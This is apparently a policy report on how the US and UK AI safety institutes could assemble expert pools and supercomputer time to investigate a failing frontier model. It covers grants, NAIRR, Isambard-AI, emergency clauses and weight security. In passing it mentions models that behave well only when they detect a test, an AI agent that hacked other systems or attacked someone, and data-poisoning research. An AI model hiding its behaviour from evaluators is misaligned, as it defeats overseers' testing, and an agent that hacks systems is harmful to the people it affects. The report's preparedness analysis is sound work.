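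The consortium has outlived the safety institute it was named after, but it continues as a body for writing standards. None of its six task groups is for responding to incidents. Three draft testing standards, templates for documenting AI systems, and tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts. A fourth looks for gaps in the science of evaluation. The other two are closer to crisis work. One works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, to study weaknesses in language models, including their susceptibility to attack. The other, which NIST had to restart, shares methods for testing models on chemical and biological security.

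### AISI's grants

AISI's first grant scheme funded 20 projects on the risks AI poses to infrastructure and society. The institute's Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security, according to AISI's *Grants*.

The Alignment Project is much larger. It funds research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and on keeping those systems under human control. It began in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had made its first 60 awards, in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The average is about £450,000 per project. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, and several philanthropic funds.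 Amazon Web Services supplies cloud computing, and teams can also get credits for using commercial models. A team that already had an account could start work on an open-weight model on the first day of a crisis, if AISI let it use its credits for that.

AISI also learned a lot about applicants it did not fund. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team then spent about four weeks working on its proposal with a research sponsor from AISI's network. So for around 100 teams, AISI can call someone who should have a good idea of what they can do.

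The pool may not grow soon. In February AISI promised a second round for the summer, but by August AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI still expected to run other academic grants. The existing agreements will also expire. One award pays for five full-time researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, for two years. If that is typical, many of the agreements will end in 2028.

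AISI could not fill gaps in the pool by making new grants during a crisis. The Challenge Fund's timetable allowed up to ten weeks from application to decision. Nearly seven months passed between the Alignment Project's launch and the announcement of its awards.

### What the lists contain

If a frontier model failed overnight, the institute's director might open the list of members or grant holders the next morning. The table compares what NIST asks for on the consortium's application form with what AISI asks for in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

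| The director needs to know | NIST consortium | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Who the people are | The lead researcher and project team | The main contact and key collaborators |
| What they know | The organisation's main area of expertise | The team's five most relevant pieces of work |
| Their citizenship | Only whether the organisation is based abroad | Only the organisation's country |
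| Whether they have a security clearance | No | No |
| Whether they can leave their jobs | No | No |

Both institutes also vet applicants, and their files may contain more information. But they weren't recruiting for emergencies, so they had little reason to ask about security clearances or notice periods.

NIST's list is better on names, because everyone who takes part through a member organisation must appear in its CRADA, even those who help only informally or temporarily. But a whole university selects "explainability and interpretability" as a single option, so the director can't tell which of the named people have studied the internals of a large model. AISI's list gives a better idea of skills, because five papers show fairly well what a team can do.

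NIST's rule about names would cause delays in a crisis. A professor on the list might recommend a colleague who knows the failing model better, but that colleague could not take part until NIST had returned a signed amendment naming them. In July NIST told members that it would process such changes only after it had finished the amendments that followed the consortium's renaming. The director would do better to bring in the colleague under another contract.

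Neither institute's published terms oblige anyone to help in an emergency. Consortium members agree to work on measurement. AISI expects Challenge Fund recipients to deliver their projects, report progress and attend regular meetings. Alignment Project grants could discourage a team from helping, because AISI pays them monthly in arrears after the team has reported on its milestones. Researchers who paused their project for two weeks to help might therefore delay their own funding. AISI could prevent this by emailing the team on the day or adding a sentence to its next grant agreement.

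Some of the money may not come through AISI. Amii (2026), a Canadian research institute, announced that two of its researchers' projects had received Alignment Project funding through the Canadian safety institute's research programme. If AISI wanted those researchers to pause their projects, it might have to ask the Canadian funder first.

The consortium's secrecy rules mostly protect NIST. Members may describe their participation only in wording that NIST has approved, and they must send NIST their opinion articles for clearance. These rules would not protect a company's logs or model weights. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* reports that any research touching on national security would go to separate groups that NIST selects, and that NIST would set their security requirements after the consortium's relaunch. If a crisis came before NIST settled those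 requirements, members would have no agreed way to handle secret material.

It is also unclear who would be liable if an outside expert leaked a model's weights or gave advice that made matters worse. Neither NIST's answers to members' questions nor AISI's guidance explains who would pay. The full agreements may cover liability, but they would do so for ordinary research, where a mistake usually costs less. A university might well worry about being sued for its advice, as BP's rivals did in 2010, and its lawyers could raise this before letting a professor travel.

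### From 60 teams to five people

The pool of experts shrinks quickly when the director needs a particular skill. Suppose an institute has funded 60 teams of four and needs five people who can examine a model's internal workings to find out why it ignored its instructions. The team size and the fractions below are illustrative guesses.

| Step | Share kept | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the 60 teams | | 240 |
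| Can examine a model's internal workings | 15% | 36 |
| Can start within two days and stay for a fortnight | One-third | 12 |
| Eligible to see the secret material | Half | 6 |
| Have no tie to the company under investigation | Two-thirds | 4 |

The institute ends up one person short, although it began with 240 researchers who all work on AI safety.

The first cut excludes many researchers because alignment research covers so many subjects. AISI's awards span mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields, and it highlighted three projects to show the range. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Stanford researchers are trying to make model training more predictable. Researchers at LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, are building a system whose reasoning people can inspect. All three projects may prove valuable,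 but none is mainly about taking apart a model that somebody else has built.

Availability depends on the time of year and on the expert's job and nationality. Most professors can't abandon a course in the middle of term. Doctoral students and postdocs are freer, and the Institute for Law & AI lists academic breaks as an advantage of recruiting from universities. It also notes that a significant share of AI doctoral students in the United States are foreign nationals, many of whom could not get a security clearance. AISI's grant holders are in eight countries, which raises a similar problem for classified work in Britain.

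The last reduction in the pool comes from conflicts of interest. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, and AISI's guidance lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria. If the failed model were OpenAI's, some investigators might owe part of their salaries to the company. Most of them would probably still be fair, but a minister would have to defend their findings in public.

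The result depends heavily on the guesses. If only 10% of the researchers have the skill, the institute is left with fewer than three people. If the failing model is open-weight and nothing about the case is secret, the eligibility step disappears and eight remain. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, which they may not be. AI companies are keen to hire specialists in models' internal workings, so these specialists might be more likely than other academics to have ties to a company.

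Multiplied together, the four shares leave one person in 60, so the institute would need 300 people, or 75 teams, to end up with five. Raising one of the shares would probably be cheaper. The Institute for Law & AI suggests "zero-hour" arrangements, which keep experts on retainer so that they can start at once. If paying for people's release doubled the share who could come, from one-third to two-thirds, the 60 teams would yield eight people instead of four. An institute could also prepare for a crisis by reserving a few grants in each round for teams that study large models from the inside.

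### What contacts are worth without a duty to serve

Four people may still be worth a lot, because the search would otherwise start from nothing. The Institute for Law & AI found no central database of AI security experts in the United States and concluded that the academic ones are widely scattered. In 2023, government auditors found that even the Defense Department had significant trouble identifying its own AI workforce. If an institute had a list of 60 team leaders, five staff members making 15-minute calls could call them all in three hours. They would also hear about colleagues who were not on the list, since a researcher who can't come usually knows someone who might.

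Personal contacts can work quickly, and Steven Chu assembled his advisers for the oil spill by telephone. But people tend to phone those they already know and admire, and few of Chu's advisers were experts in drilling. A list of experts organised by skill would help a director avoid choosing by reputation, and AISI nearly has one.

Some members of the pool could also help without seeing anything secret. The ELLIS Institute team in Tübingen studies test awareness, a model's ability to detect when someone is testing it. Investigators who rerun a failing model need to know whether it behaves well only because it has recognised the rerun as a test. The team could explain how to check for that in an hour-long phone call, without seeing any logs. This help is limited, but it needs no clearance and could begin on the first day.

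Trust may be harder to replace than a list of names. A company is more likely to hand its records to a stranger if an institute it already deals with can vouch for that person, and AISI's staff can vouch for researchers whose work they have followed for a year. The NIST consortium offers less of this trust because many of its members have probably met CAISI's staff only in large groups, if at all. However, one person now heads both NIST and CAISI, so using the consortium's list would not require another agency's permission.

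These pools go out of date as students graduate, postdocs move to companies, and telephone numbers stop working. NIST's amendments gave each member a reason to correct its list of people in 2026, and AISI hears regularly from its grant holders while it funds them. Either institute could find out how much of its pool is usable by phoning every team leader one morning without warning and asking who could start within two days. The answers would replace at least one of the guesses in the table above.

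## The US National AI Research Resource as standby computing

An expert who agrees to help at the start of a crisis still needs somewhere to run the failing model. Few university departments own enough AI chips, so many American academics borrow them through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, leads the programme. NAIRR matches researchers with computing time, AI models, data and training that federal agencies and companies contribute. Britain has a similar programme, the AI Research Resource.

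President Biden ordered a pilot of the resource in October 2023 and gave NSF 90 days to launch it (NSF, 2024). The pilot opened in January 2024 with ten other agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations (insideHPC, *NSF to Launch Advanced Computing National AI Research Resource Pilot*, 2024). By September 2026 it had served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states.

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). On 1 September, NSF announced an operations centre that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, on a five-year, $35 million award (Bruch, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The award covers management and coordination but no new machines,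 according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so NAIRR will still depend on computing resources that others lend it.

Congress has not yet put NAIRR into law, though the House Science Committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 for the CREATE AI Act, which would do so. None of the package of AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, but its sponsor hoped for a vote on a combined bill in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A Senate version of the Act would give NSF's director a year after enactment to set up the resource (BillTrack50, *CREATE AI Act*, 2026). Until a bill passes, NSF can shrink or close NAIRR on its own, which is a real risk because the agency terminated many grants from April 2025 onwards, including some for AI research.

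### Machines and donors

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists the programme's machines. The most useful for a crisis are five university systems, which together have 1,360 Nvidia H100 or closely related chips.

A GPU hour is one AI chip used for one hour. The last column of the table shows how long each machine would take to supply 50,000 GPU hours if it did nothing else. The 50,000 figure comes from a sample request that *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) describes as excellent.

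| Machine | Host | H100-type chips | Days to supply 50,000 GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 | 3.4 |
| DeltaAI | University of Illinois | 456 | 4.6 |
| Expanse AI | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 | 15 |
| Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 | 26 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 | 26 |

An award of that size could support a serious investigation. Investigators need about 3,000 attempts to catch a failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts, and the award would cover eight chips running for two hours on each.

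NAIRR also includes hundreds of older chips and some experimental ones at Argonne National Laboratory. In October 2026 Georgia Tech opened Nexus, a supercomputer that will support the programme.

Microsoft and IBM contribute cloud computing, while OpenAI and Anthropic contribute access to their models. Voltage Park, a cloud company, wrote in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* that it was giving one million H100 hours, enough for 20 awards of 50,000 hours each. Donations can also stop, and in January 2026 Dahan listed the contributions from Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's cloud services as "on pause".

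### How to apply, and how long it takes

According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, the programme accepts federal agencies, FFRDCs, universities and nonprofits, so CAISI and the national laboratories could apply. Everyone on a project must work through an organisation physically based in the United States, which seems to rule out AISI. Only a few machines are restricted to US citizens.

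The applicant writes a proposal of up to three pages that explains the goal, the method and the computing needed, and names every team member. Reviews happen roughly monthly, and at least two reviewers read each proposal. A committee then matches successful projects to machines and may grant less computing than requested. Applicants hear within three months, and setup on the machine takes another one to three weeks. A project can last up to a year. The award does not pay for anyone's time, so an institute would have to fund the researchers separately.

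Reviewers also check the applicant's arithmetic. Michael and Middelkoop criticise a sample request for 18,000 hours on a group of four chips because the applicant justified it with earlier experiments that had used no more than about 2,000 GPU hours each, without connecting the two figures. Investigators in a crisis would struggle to justify their request because they can't calculate how many runs they need until they know how often the failure occurs, and they need computing time to find that out.

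A start-up project is quicker to get approved. The applicant fills in a short online form and gets a decision within two weeks. The project can use only one machine, for up to three months, and NAIRR caps the amount of computing.

Even this route would have been slow in July 2026. If the outside researchers had sent in a start-up request on 29 July, the day they reached their agreement with OpenAI, they would have heard back by 12 August and started work between 19 August and 2 September. They actually published their report on 26 August. With a full request, they might have waited until November.

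The promised waiting time has lengthened as the programme has grown. The first call, in January 2024, promised reviews and answers every two weeks, according to SDSC (2024). That spring the Argonne facility promised a decision by the end of the month for requests that arrived by the 15th. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* later moved this deadline to the end of the following month, and by 2026 the limit was three months. Some applicants may hear sooner than promised, but the first call shows that NSF can run a two-week review for full projects.

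### The secure branch

From the start, NSF planned a branch called NAIRR Secure, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, for research on data that needs protection. In practice, each machine has its own security arrangements. Dahan lists one specialised environment, a secure enclave where researchers can analyse federal data without exposing the people the data describes. The enclave suits tax or health records and could perhaps be adapted to hold a chatbot's conversation logs, but it was designed for statistics and may not have the chips to run a large model.

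None of the published guidance offers a machine for classified work. In June 2026, San Diego's supercomputer centre announced that a cluster NAIRR does not use now meets NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for sensitive but unclassified information (Bruch 2026, *SDSC System Launches Secure Environment for NIH Controlled Access Data Research*). That is probably the highest level a university system usually reaches. NIST publishes a stricter supplement for data that well-resourced hackers are likely to target, which would certainly include the weights of a frontier model. A company would be right to refuse to put those weights on a shared university machine that meets only the ordinary standard.

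Applying to NAIRR also discloses information. Under the 2024 instructions, applicants had to leave out anything proprietary because staff from several sites would read the proposal. NAIRR publishes each project's title, abstract and lead researcher, and requires researchers to make their results open. An institute confidentially checking whether a popular model had a dangerous flaw would therefore reveal its suspicion publicly, unless NSF made an exception.

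### How it would work as a reserve

Dahan lists four ways to apply, none of them for emergencies: research projects, teaching, start-up projects and partnerships with particular companies. Neither Dahan nor the programme's FAQ mentions a block of computing time that a director could hand out immediately, and neither do the House committee's and BillTrack50's summaries of the CREATE AI Act. Congress could easily add such a block, since Roll Call reported that the draft framework behind the package would put both CAISI and NAIRR into law.

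Interrupting running projects would set them back only slightly. If Texas gave investigators all of Vista for three and a half days, it would delay a year-long project by about 1%. Many AI jobs save their progress regularly, so researchers would not lose much work. The difficulty is that the new operations centre coordinates the machines' hosts but does not own the machines, so NSF would have to persuade a university to interrupt its users' work. The hosts may also have some computing time of their own to lend. At least 90% of Nexus goes to researchers through peer review, according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine, robotics and energy*, so Georgia Tech could perhaps lend some of the rest the same day.

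Donors are a bigger problem if one of them is under investigation. Every provider has a representative on the committee that matches projects to machines, so OpenAI could learn that somebody wanted to investigate it. Applicants can prevent this by asking only for government-funded machines and requesting that NAIRR hide their proposal from the companies. But investigators who need the company's own model would have to run their questions on its servers, where its staff could see them. A donor could also pause its contribution, as three appear to have done for other reasons. OpenAI gave its outside investigators free access to its models after the July intrusion, so a donor might cooperate, but its help would be voluntary.

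The programme has useful people as well as machines. Staff at the supercomputer centres know how to install software, move large files and split a model across many chips, which could take an outside expert days without help. The users are a more mixed group, working in fields such as agriculture, drug discovery and cybersecurity. But NAIRR's public list of awards shows what each team has done and which machine it used, so a director looking for someone who had already tested open-weight models on DeltaAI could find them more easily there than in the NIST consortium's list of members.

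Users with computing time left on an award could start on the first day of a crisis. CAISI could therefore arrange cheap standby access by applying for a year's award in advance and renewing it annually. Reviewers want applicants to be ready to use the time immediately, so CAISI couldn't hold all of it in reserve. It could use some of the time to record how the main open-weight models normally behave, and keep enough for an emergency. NAIRR's research priorities include AI security and trust, so such a project should qualify.

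### Open-weight models, and the case for renting instead

NAIRR seems best suited to reproducing a failure in an open-weight model. Investigators don't need a company's permission to run one, and they have nothing secret to protect. NAIRR's rule that results must be open helps here, because thousands of other people may be running the same model and need to know what triggers the failure. Several teams could try to reproduce the failure independently on different machines, and researchers without US citizenship could use most of those machines.

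A bill in Congress might make university machines more important for this work. It would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Many open-weight models are Chinese, including the one Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack. Unless the final bill exempts testing, CAISI might not be able to run such a model on its own computers during a crisis, while a university probably still could.

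Some failures would be risky to reproduce on a shared machine. If the model had hacked into other systems, investigators would have to stop it from doing so again, and AISI's incident in July showed that even an experienced team can get this wrong. A university might refuse to allow the test at all. Chameleon, one of the smaller NAIRR systems, lends users whole physical machines, which would be easier to isolate than a shared server.

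The strongest objection to using the National AI Research Resource this way is that investigators could rent computers from a commercial cloud service. A customer with an account can start a small machine within minutes, without reviewers, a three-page proposal or a public abstract. At an illustrative $4 per GPU hour, 50,000 hours would cost $200,000, or 2% of CAISI's annual budget. House Republicans hope to pass a bill by 3 January 2027 that would give CAISI $100 million a year until 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The same computing would then take 0.2% of CAISI's budget, and the agency would have little reason to wait for free time.

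Large blocks of chips are harder to rent at short notice than small ones. Big cloud providers often prefer long contracts with the largest AI companies, and smaller customers struggle to get capacity, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, which relayed a Politico story. The biggest providers also have conflicts of interest, since Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A newer company, National Compute, plans to pool chips from many providers and let customers reserve blocks or pay only for what they use. It intends to give the government $100 million in credits, but these are for the Genesis Mission's scientific research, and the company's network is still under construction.

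Renting is still nearly always faster than applying to NAIRR, provided the institute already has a contract with a provider. CAISI should probably rent for the first few days, when it needs a few dozen chips and a quick answer. NAIRR would be more useful from the second or third week, when academics without a cloud budget want to check the result. By then, a start-up request submitted on the first day would be coming through.

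## The UK AI Research Resource as a crisis reserve

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers and companies free time on supercomputers at two universities. The British government paid for most of AIRR's computing and decides who uses it, so it could take over part of a machine in an emergency more easily than NSF could with NAIRR's borrowed machines. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) to use AIRR to respond quickly to urgent needs, "including public health threats and security scenarios".

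### The machines and the plans for more

AIRR's main machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, four times as many as NAIRR's five main university systems combined. Isambard-AI's chips are arranged in 1,362 groups of four, and each group shares about 864 gigabytes of memory, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. The machine can do 21 quintillion calculations a second (21 AI exaFLOPS) at the low precision that AI tolerates, and about a hundredth of that at the higher precision of traditional scientific computing.

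The second machine is at Cambridge. In 2025 it was Dawn, which had 1,024 Intel chips, according to DSIT's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2025). DSIT and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, have since paid for a new system called Zenith. The government's *AI Research Resource* web page now lists Zenith in Dawn's place but does not give its size. The chip company AMD joined the list of partners in August 2026, while the page still named Dawn, so Zenith may well use AMD chips.

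DSIT plans to expand AIRR from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030. The table compares the Roadmap's plans with progress reported in DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), which invites organisations to host the next machine, and in an April 2026 parliamentary answer by Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister.

| Plan | Due | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI in full service | Mid-2025 | Done, with users from August 2025 |
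| Cloud service | No date in the Roadmap | Still to come in July 2026 |
| National supercomputer at Edinburgh | 2027 | Still a plan in April 2026 |
| New £750 million AI supercomputer | Early 2028, with a second phase in 2029–30 | DSIT was looking for a host in summer 2026 |
| 420 AI exaFLOPS | 2030 | Depends mostly on machines that nobody has built yet |

The Edinburgh machine is a separate national service that will mainly run scientific simulations, although its chips will also handle AI. The cloud service would probably help more in a crisis, because DSIT wants it to supply "burst capacity", meaning extra chips on demand. Officials planned to meet suppliers in December 2025, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. The government published a call for cloud access on 17 July 2026, but at the end of that month DSIT still described the service as a future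 addition. For a crisis in the next year, the reserve consists of Isambard-AI, Zenith and possibly some cloud computing.

### How researchers normally get time

The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* compares the three routes UKRI offers to Isambard-AI. The last column of the table below shows how many chips a team could run continuously on each award if it spread its hours evenly.

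| Route | Who it is for | GPU hours | Length | Average chips in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers, especially first-time users | Up to 10,000 | Up to 3 months | Up to 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | Up to 3 months | Up to 9 |
| AI open access | Projects in priority sciences | 50,000 to 1,400,000 | 6 or 12 months | 6 to 320 |

The open access route is the only one large enough for a serious investigation, and it is slow. The *AI open access call* (2026) closed to applications on 17 July 2026 and allowed no project to start before 24 August. Each applicant reviews up to five other applicants' proposals, and UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers and uses a partial lottery to choose among good ones. The call's priorities include fusion, materials and medical research. A proposal to investigate why an AI agent had attacked somebody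 would have to qualify under "AI for scientific discovery".

An earlier call, the *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), gave scientists a month just to apply. In June 2025 the government tried a faster approach with its *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*. It invited short projects in four areas, including defence and national security, and promised rapid review by an independent panel. A crisis call could work the same way, with the panel chosen beforehand.

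The technical setup would hardly delay anyone. Once UKRI approves a project, AIRR's online portal creates the accounts and storage in seconds, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. But *AIRPORTAL* (Alam, 2026) shows that applicants must pass checks by both the body that awards the time and the machine's operator before access begins.

Researchers who already have an award could start sooner but could not use it all at once. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing asks users in its *Resource Management Model* to spread their hours over the life of a project, because using a year's allocation in a month would be unfair to others. UKRI also sets usage quotas. A professor with a million hours left would therefore need an exception to use 200,000 of them in a week on a failing model.

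### The crisis clause

DSIT listed "Acting fast in times of crisis" among five principles for allocating time on AIRR, and explained it in one sentence. UKRI has since made the principle a condition of use. In the 2026 open access call, UKRI and DSIT reserve the right to pause users' access to make room for high priority projects and "urgent national requirements". The notice for the November 2025 science call contained no such condition, so the condition may be new.

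The clause leaves most of the practical questions open:

- **Who can trigger it.** UKRI and the government department can. By September 2026 the department in the call was the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which had apparently taken over DSIT's role. The call does not name an official who gives the order or explain how AISI would ask for it.
- **Who has to give way.** The clause covers the winners of open access awards. It does not mention AISI's own share or the companies that the Sovereign AI Unit, a government investment fund, supports.
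- **How much notice they get.** UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* promises "as much notice as possible" and help with rescheduling, but no fixed period.
- **Whether anyone has used or rehearsed it.** Neither version of the call mentions a past use or an exercise. A large pause would have affected many researchers, and some of them would probably have complained publicly, so it has probably not happened.

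The operator would have to carry out the order. Its administrators may suspend or cancel jobs "to protect the overall health of the service", which applies more clearly to technical faults than to a national emergency. UKRI's authority is clearer. In *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity* (2024), Williams and Alam, who work on the machine, reported that its grant terms give UKRI discretion over its use and priorities. They also described a proposal to let users reserve blocks of chips in advance. If the machine now offers reservations, clearing space for AISI should be technically routine.

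The disruption would be small. A quarter of Isambard-AI is 1,362 chips, which would supply 228,816 GPU hours in a week of continuous running. That is more than four times the smallest open access award and about a sixth of the largest. A team spreading the largest award over a year would use about 160 chips at a time and take two months to use as many hours. The 3,000-run investigation in the NAIRR example needs 48,000 hours, which a quarter of the machine could supply in about a day and a half. Actual output would be somewhat lower, because some chips are always under repair and gaps between jobs leave others idle.

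The week would take about 0.5% of the machine's annual capacity from other users. If they shared the loss equally, each would fall less than two days behind. UKRI could therefore hold a rehearsal each year. Clearing a quarter of the machine for one day would use less than a thousandth of its annual capacity, and it would show how many hours pass between AISI's telephone call and its first job. UKRI could then publish a readiness time for its chips, as NEST does for its radiation teams.

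### AISI's own share

AISI may not need the clause at first, because the Roadmap guarantees it dedicated time on AIRR. The institute decides how to use this time without applying to UKRI. DSIT expected AISI to use the machines to evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses and analyse the risks of the most advanced ones.

The government does not give the size of the share in the Roadmap or in AIRR's guidance. Williams and Alam's 2024 slides showed separate shares for the institute, the university and the National Composites Centre, which houses the machine, but gave no figures. Williams (2025) reported in *The Isambards* that DSIT allocated most of the time and that the university had 5%. The AI Security Institute tells potential recruits that it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in AIRR and the exascale supercomputing programme. Isambard-AI cost £225 million,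 so most of that sum must relate to other machines, including some that don't exist yet. The sum therefore doesn't show how many chips AISI could use at short notice.

Even a 5% share, the same as the university's, would give AISI about 272 chips. That is enough to finish the 48,000-hour investigation in a little over a week without displacing other users, though AISI would have to stop its own research during that time. The 5% is only an illustration, and AISI's real share could be much larger or smaller.

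Little is public about what AISI runs on the machine. In *UK Sovereign AI*, the University of Bristol mentions a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model by planting material in its training data. AISI did the work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. AISI's staff therefore already know how to run large experiments on Isambard-AI, which would help in an emergency. Safety work was part of the machine's purpose from the start. The grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* list AI safety research first among its uses and name the government taskforce that became AISI as a user.

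AISI could also rent GPUs from cloud companies. At the illustrative $4 per GPU hour used for NAIRR, renting the equivalent of a quarter of Isambard-AI for a week would cost about $900,000, or roughly 1% of AISI's annual budget. AISI would need AIRR most when the cloud companies are short of chips or have a conflict of interest. AIRR's listed commercial partners, Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell and HPE, mainly sell hardware.

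### Scientists and start-ups with claims on the machine

The Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million fund that backs British AI companies, has the other guaranteed share. The government offers each company up to a million GPU hours. The fund's first investment was in Callosum, which makes AI infrastructure, and six more companies received supercomputer time, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The six include Prima Mente, which uses AI to study biology, and Cosine, which makes a coding assistant.

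Isambard-AI could supply about 47.7 million GPU hours a year if every chip ran all the time. The open access call has a budget of 8 million, or 17% of that. The six start-ups could use up to 6 million in total, or 13%, if they used their full allowance within a year. With the university's 5%, these shares total about 35%. The rest covers AISI, earlier science projects, smaller awards and idle time.

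Scientists would probably have their work paused first in a crisis, because the pause clause is in their terms. The public description in Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* requires start-ups to pass due diligence and obey the law but does not mention a pause, though their individual agreements may include one. There is a reasonable case for protecting start-ups, because they have to pay their engineers during a pause and may run out of money, whereas university researchers usually still have a salary. But some academic projects are also large and long. A group building language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish has already used more than half a million hours on one research question, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*.

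Spreading the loss across all users would be fairer than stopping a few projects, and each user's delay would be trivial. It would also avoid an argument between AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which the Roadmap treats as equals. That argument could be awkward because the unit's partnerships with the AI developers Anthropic and Cohere are meant to give Britain a stake in frontier AI. If one of Anthropic's models failed, the same department could be investigating the company while trying to keep it in the country.

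### Secret material on a university machine

The British government classifies its information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* ban work above OFFICIAL on Isambard-AI. They allow material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, the more sensitive information within OFFICIAL, but only if users apply their own controls. If spies stole a model, investigators could not put SECRET intelligence about the thief on the machine.

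A company's model weights are commercial secrets and would not normally have a government classification, so the ban might not apply to them. The company would still have good reasons to refuse to upload them. Under the standard terms, the university limits its liability to £1,000 in most cases, does not back up users' data, and may share project details with UKRI. Users also agree to publish their useful results. AISI may have negotiated different terms for its own share, and would certainly need them for a confidential investigation.

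The terms would also hinder some experiments. Users may not send malicious software or try to subvert the machine's security, so investigators who wanted to rerun a hacking agent would need the university's agreement and a well-isolated part of the system. They might also struggle to add outside experts, because a project's leader can normally give accounts only to employees of the institutions on its UKRI award. AISI could deal with this in advance by naming the universities it expects to call on.

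Isambard-AI has sensible defences for a shared research machine. Williams and Alam described multi-factor login, short-lived credentials, a separate route for administrators and a switch that can cut the network. Their slides date from April 2024, before the full machine opened, and security has probably improved since. These measures mainly protect the service from intruders and careless users. A foreign intelligence service trying to copy a frontier model is much harder to stop, and the government is still working out how to do it. In *Secure AI infrastructure*, it asks companies and academics how they protect model weights in AI computing centres.

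The new £750 million machine is a chance to do better. DSIT will keep control of who uses it, and it asks potential hosts for two common security certificates, ISO 27001 and Cyber Essentials Plus, or a credible plan to obtain them by December 2028. The first phase should be running by early 2028, so the machine could operate for most of a year without the certificates. Neither certificate would permit SECRET work. DSIT also doesn't ask potential hosts how quickly they could free up capacity for the government in an emergency. Adding a small, separate section for classified work would be much easier before the machine is built.

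## Whether scientific supercomputers can support a forensic analysis of a frontier model

A quarter of Isambard-AI would help investigators only if the failing model fits in the machine's memory and the software runs on its chips. A forensic analysis involves four computing jobs. Investigators run the model to reproduce the failure, record its internal activity as it runs, retrain it to test a suspected cause, and search the logs, usually by having a second model read them.

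The developers of closed models rarely publish their size, so the calculations here use Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. It has about 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, according to Mistral (2026). News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reported that the company released the weights on 29 October 2026. At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher than its preview version on a general index of ability, and the best closed models may be larger.

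| Job | Memory | Chips with 96 GB each | Network | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | About 1,500 GB per copy | 16 per copy | Fast within a copy, slow between copies is fine | A program that runs the model, and a replica of the setting where it failed |
| Record internal activity | The same, plus a lot of disk space | 16 per copy | The same, with a fast link to storage | The same program, altered to save the activity |
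| Retrain the model | At least 16,800 GB | 175 to 350 | Fast between all the chips | A training program and, for a full test, the developer's data |
| Search the logs | About 1,500 GB per copy | 16 per copy | As for reproducing the failure | A program that runs the model, and written search instructions |

### Fitting the model into memory

A chip works quickly only with weights that are in its own memory. At one byte per parameter, Large 4's weights take about 1,050 GB. Each Isambard-AI chip has 96 GB of fast memory, so the weights need 11 chips and leave only about 6 GB free across all of them.

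Large 4's design reduces the computation it needs but not the memory. The model contains 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and each step uses only four of them plus a shared one, or about 52 billion parameters. All the experts have to stay in memory because the model picks different ones as it goes, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026).

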